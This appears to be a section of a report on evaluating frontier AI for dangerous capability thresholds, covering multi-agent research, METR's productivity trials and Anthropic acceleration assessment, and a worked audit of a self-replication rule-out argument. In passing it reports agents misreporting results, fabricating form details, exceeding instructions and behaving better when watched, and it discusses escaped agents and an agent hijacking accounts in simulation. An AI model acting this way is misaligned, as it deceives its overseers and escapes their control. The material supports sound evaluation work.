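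### Is the problem judgment, feedback or the graders?

Disagreement between graders explains only part of the shortfall. The models also fell short in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where the graders were confident that both papers should be rejected, and on Epoch's test, which had a numerical result. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their researchers and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 37% of cases, the researchers had misread a proposal, found it confusing, interpreted the task differently or not known about earlier work. More time would probably have resolved most of those. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different views of what matters, and these might well persist after a year of discussion.

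Slow feedback explains how models came to have this weakness better than it explains how they behaved during the tests. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer quickly, so models get far more practice at coding and mathematics than at choosing research directions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, however, received criticism throughout the project and had days left to act on it.

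Fast, undisputed feedback isn't always enough for models to improve, either. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which Epoch researchers had leading models play a complex board game 30 times and keep notes on what they had learned. The models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not improve.

The important difference may be whether the feedback identifies the mistake. When a proof fails, a mathematician can often find the line where it goes wrong. A lost board game or a disappointing experimental result could stem from any of a dozen earlier decisions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents blamed the hypothesis when the problem was often the data. This explanation is a guess, and Kirgis and his coauthors disagreed about whether they had seen poor judgment, a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. An evaluator could test the guess by repeating the experiment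 and telling some of the agents which decision caused each failure. If only those agents recovered, the weakness would be in diagnosing failures, and a developer that found a way to train that skill could remove the weakness quite suddenly.

### What one agent's score leaves out

Unlike an agent working alone, an agent with helpers has to divide the job and explain it to them, and both are harder than they sound. It has to guess what the helpers don't know, which the phishing agent of 2023 failed to do, and the helpers have to notice when an instruction makes no sense.

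Agents can also correct one another. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the lead agent was told to check its helpers' work. The researchers found five cases where a helper invented or misreported a result, and the lead agent caught all five. Testing only the helpers would have made the system look less reliable, and less dangerous, than it was. But the lead agent and its helpers ran on the same model, so they probably shared some misconceptions that neither would question.

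### Teams of agents and single agents

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports one of the best results for a team of agents. A lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 divided each question among helpers running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and the team scored 90% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own test of research questions. The team was suited to questions like finding the board members of every information technology company in a stock index, since each helper could take a few companies and ignore the rest.

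But the team also used more tokens. Anthropic estimated that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as the single agent. Extra attempts alone can raise the success rate considerably. Suppose one agent completes a task 30% of the time. Four agents that never communicate have a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% chance that at least one succeeds, if their attempts are independent. A team of four that succeeds 60% of the time has twice the success rate of one agent, but its members would have done better working separately, provided somebody could tell which attempt had worked.

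*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) made a fairer comparison by giving teams and single agents similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parallel parts, a team with one agent in charge did about 80% better than an agent working alone. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The teams had to use part of their budget on messages, which left less for planning.

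Software is a good example of the difficulty, because two people can easily write good code that doesn't work together. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. The features were compatible, but the agents' code could conflict if they didn't coordinate. Pairs succeeded about 30% less often on average than one agent doing both jobs. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke their commitments and misjudged what their partners would do.

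These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate much better. The difference between work that needs little coordination and work that needs a lot will probably outlast the specific results. A thousand agents looking for weak passwords at a thousand companies hardly need to communicate, so a single agent's score will understate what they can do together. Several agents running one hidden network have to agree on who pays which bill and when to move, so their individual scores may overstate the danger.

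### How much judgment danger requires

A person might spend one day choosing the direction of a research project and nine days doing the work. If agents cut the nine days to one, including the time the person spends checking their work, the project takes two days instead of ten. Research then goes five times as fast, though the agents have contributed no judgment about what to study. Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents may not need to do open-ended research to speed up AI development. Evaluators who use a rule-out argument in which good research judgment is a necessary activity could therefore clear a system that was already accelerating research dangerously.

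A criminal using an agent can supply judgment in the same way, by choosing the victim and deciding when to stop. An agent that has escaped human control must work out for itself whom to trust and when a security team has become suspicious, and it may not survive its first serious mistake. Weak judgment lowers the danger most for an escaped agent, though less if many copies can try separately and one copy's failure doesn't expose the others.

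Even without a harmful plan, a skilled agent with access to real systems can do damage if it misjudges what it is allowed to do. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. METR has investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz complained in November that Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted.

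More ability doesn't necessarily make such accidents rarer. If a new model oversteps its instructions half as often per task, but its developer trusts it with ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many incidents. Each may also be worse, because a more capable agent can get past obstacles that would have stopped a less capable one.

TASTE and the shadow evaluations measure whether a model can recognise or do good research. Skill at this need not predict whether a model will ignore a restriction that stands in its way or stop to ask, so evaluators need a separate test of restraint. They could give an agent a task that it can't finish within the rules, in an environment where it can do no harm, and count how often it stops, asks for help or carries on regardless.

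## Measuring the whole and deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

A test of restraint would make an evaluator's list of activities even longer. Evaluators can also skip the list and measure what it is supposed to predict, such as how much faster people work with AI or how quickly a company's models improve. They then don't have to calculate how the parts combine, but they must work out what caused the result and often wait months for it.

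### Trials with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

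The AI tools in that trial are long out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut task time by 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, and by 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved any time.

METR believes the real savings were larger, because the trial missed some of the work that AI helps with most. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

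Gaps like these can hide a large effect. A programmer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. If AI shortens six of them to nine hours and the other four to three, it saves 34% of the total time. If the programmer holds back those four, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. It isn't clear that METR's gaps were this serious. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks resembled those, including them would not have raised the average above 12%, though programmers may have held back the tasks that AI would have shortened most.

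Agents have also made it harder to time a task, since people often work on something else while an agent runs. METR now considers this trial method unreliable. METR could pay people more for shorter, more intensive trials, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none, but then even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part.

These problems make AI look less useful, and so less dangerous, than it is. Even a perfect trial would measure only how much AI helps a person, which may be very different from what an agent can do alone.

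### One real project at a time

Evaluators can instead give an agent a single real project and closely study what it does. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open-world evaluation. The project should be long and messy, and people may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. Benchmarks can't easily allow such help, so a capable agent may fail one because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors.

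Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to make a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and most of the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without prompting, the agent handed these checks to helper agents and shortened its memory files, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

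People had to step in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth time, the agent couldn't find login details it had already received, much like the 2023 agents that lost their credentials. The records also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. Anyone who checked only whether Apple published the app would have missed this.

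One success is weak evidence of reliability. After one success in one attempt, the 95% lower bound on an agent's success rate is only 5%, because an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues therefore use these evaluations to learn what an agent can do rather than to rank models. The agent also never had to deal with a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections.

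Human help can make an agent look more autonomous, and so more dangerous, than it is. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention and publishing the logs and costs. They told the agent they were evaluating it, which matters little when testing ability but could spoil a test of restraint, because a model may behave better when it knows someone is checking. For the most dangerous tasks, evaluators still have to substitute a harmless project or a simulation.

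### Asking the people who use AI

Surveys are cheaper and cover many more kinds of work. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

AI can speed up work by more than it raises the work's value, because people also use it for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on important work that would have taken 60 hours without AI, and the other ten on charts that would have taken 100. The researcher has done 160 hours' worth of work in 40, a fourfold speed-up. If the charts are worthless, the value of the week's work has risen only 1.5 times, from 40 hours' worth of important work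 to 60.

People may also misjudge the value. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. It could see the resulting public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers had been in 2025. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

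In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed it. METR suggested that companies ask about value rather than speed, and ask managers about their employees rather than rely on self-reports.

Anthropic also counted the code its contributors added per day, which was eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic produces, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. Even if he is right, researchers who produce twice as much might still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so Anthropic's models wouldn't necessarily improve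 twice as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had an unusual chance to study the pace of a whole company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. The data covered benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI usage. The team did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

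In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, but AP (2026) left out that qualification when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

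The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Naam also used. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

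Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a worse guide to real progress.

It is even harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed about 80%, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another described trying far more ideas, each of which would once have taken a day or two to implement. In informal Slack polls, which METR gave little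 weight, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

The team was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, which rules out one explanation for the speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that progress may instead have become easier for a while, for instance because reinforcement learning started to produce results. Davidson thinks Anthropic's speed-up is good evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel out almost all the benefit of extra research labour, but also thinks the shortage could still become a problem later.

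The guess that AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace matters if a threshold concerns what AI has caused. If the pace has doubled, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old rate under that guess, or 1.5 times if AI accounts for half the increase. At the ends of METR's plausible range for the overall pace, with AI's share still at 80%, the figure would be about 1.2 or 2.6. These calculations assume that the effects of each cause simply add up, but new staff may achieve more because they have better AI.

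METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. A rule-out argument based on that inability would have understated the danger because the pace was already doubling.

Readers can check only some of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. A check of how Anthropic divided computing power between safety and capabilities research was also planned, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached any conclusion.

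Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions are a reason to think METR's private case is stronger than its public one. That seems plausible, since METR saw more and still reached its conclusion. But METR noted that some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders might have interpreted it differently.

### Google's different finding

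In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own progress. According to Decrypt, Google found no significant speed-up, despite its heavy use of AI to write code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

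Both findings could be right, because the companies may use AI differently. But the companies also used different indexes, and AI could be helping even if an index stays steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace.

DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reported that by late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting the company's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. Much may have changed in a few weeks, or AI may have helped all along without producing a measurable acceleration. An executive's explanation is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but it is a good reason to measure the trend again.

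### How developers word their thresholds

Developers have defined thresholds for AI research partly by the work a model can do and partly by the pace of progress. The table shows both kinds of threshold in earlier versions of three companies' policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

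| Company | Work the model can do | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities |
| OpenAI | Act as a research scientist better than any human | Produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for months |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automate any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Have already accelerated AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate |

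Evaluators can use research tasks to test for the abilities in the middle column, though they then have to show that the tasks represent the job. For the last column, they need records of the company's progress and an explanation of what changed it. OpenAI called its two criteria a leading and a lagging indicator, since a model would probably acquire the ability before the company could observe months of faster progress.

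Anthropic's public statements changed a lot over a few months. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Reporting 1.97 as "less than two" is accurate, but it makes the danger seem further off than the evidence supports.

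After METR published its assessment on 5 November, its employee Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Under its current policy, the threshold is met if the company observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore didn't have to settle how much of the past speed-up AI had caused.

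A company can deal with such uncertainty by deciding in advance how strong the evidence has to be. If it wants an early warning, it should act once crossing the threshold becomes plausible. For a threshold of two, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 meets that standard. But if the company wants to claim that it remains below two, the whole plausible range should be below two, and METR's extends above it.

### Why overall pace is not enough

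A change in pace takes time to show up. If an index normally rises 12 points a year and the pace doubles, it will be only three points above its old trend after three months. One unusually good model could easily cause a gap that size. By the time the evidence is convincing, the company may have used several more models to do its research.

Outsiders may notice even later. METR dated each model from when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, which can be well before a public release. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the internal models makes a lasting acceleration more convincing. Even a close observer, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, had expected less, forecasting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

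Outsiders also have trouble checking evidence about a company's overall pace, because much of it is confidential. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders can, however, repeat a published test of an activity if they have access to the model.

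Tests of individual activities can also reveal a change sooner and help explain it. Suppose a company's progress accelerates just after it releases a new model to its staff. If the model is much better at writing experimental code but no better at choosing experiments, evaluators can check the company's records for signs that staff are running more experiments of the same quality. If the model is no better at any research activity, hiring or extra computing power becomes a more likely explanation. The company can run these tests before its staff start using the model, which gives it a chance to restrict the model in time.

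### A worked audit

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a model's ability to keep a copy of itself running on rented machines for a month without human help. The developer divides the job into 20 activities, and the model passes 17. In all 30 trials of another activity, it fails to open an account with a company that rents out machines. The developer announces that the model is below the threshold because it failed a necessary activity every time.

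The developer's rule-out argument depends on the necessary activity that the model failed, so the 17 passes don't support the conclusion. If the model had passed only five activities, the developer could have made the same argument, and there would have been less reason to worry about the rest of the job.

Thirty failures don't prove that the model can never open an account. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of failing 30 times in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

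p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So the model might still succeed in almost 10% of attempts. The developer would need 299 failures in a row to lower that upper bound to 1%.

This calculation assumes the trials were independent. If the evaluator tried six rental companies five times each, and the model met the same obstacle every time at a given company, the 30 trials provide little more evidence than six independent trials would. The upper bound then rises to about 39%. The evaluator should also read the records of the failures, because the model may have refused to try or encountered a broken web page.

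Next, the evaluator should find out how many attempts the model would get in the real world. With a 9.5% chance each time, 20 independent attempts would give it an 86% chance of opening at least one account. If rental companies block an applicant after two failures, the chance is much lower, unless the model can apply under another name.

The claim also assumes that the model must open an account to get a machine. To check this, the evaluator could ask the model, in a closed simulation, to get a machine any way it can. If it takes over somebody else's account in 6 of 20 trials, opening an account isn't necessary and the rule-out argument fails. If the model finds no other way, and specialists can't suggest one that works, the argument becomes much stronger.

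A person could open the account for the model, but this wouldn't put the model above the threshold, which specifies "without human help". A criminal could still use the model to run a hidden network, so the developer needs to consider that danger separately, even if its claim about the threshold is true.

Activities missing from the list matter less in this rule-out argument than they would in a rule-in argument. If the developer forgot to test whether the model notices that its copy has stopped, the real job is harder than the list suggests, and the 17 passes make the model look more dangerous than it is. That omission doesn't weaken the rule-out argument, but leaving out a way for the model to get a machine does.

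Finally, the evaluator could run the whole job in the simulation ten times from the start, and ten more times with an account already open. If the model fails all of the first ten runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 26%, so those runs add only modest evidence that it can't do the job. The second set may be more informative. If the model finishes seven of those ten runs, getting an account is the main thing stopping it, and one helpful person or a slightly better model could change that. If it finishes none, it probably has other serious weaknesses, and the evaluator can check where each run failed.

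If the developer has only the original 30 trials, and they were independent and fair, it can conclude only that the model opens an account in fewer than about one in ten attempts with the tools and rental companies tested. It can't yet say whether the model is below the threshold. To show that it is, the developer would need to establish that the model can't succeed through repeated attempts or by another route, and check again whenever it improved the model or gave it new tools.
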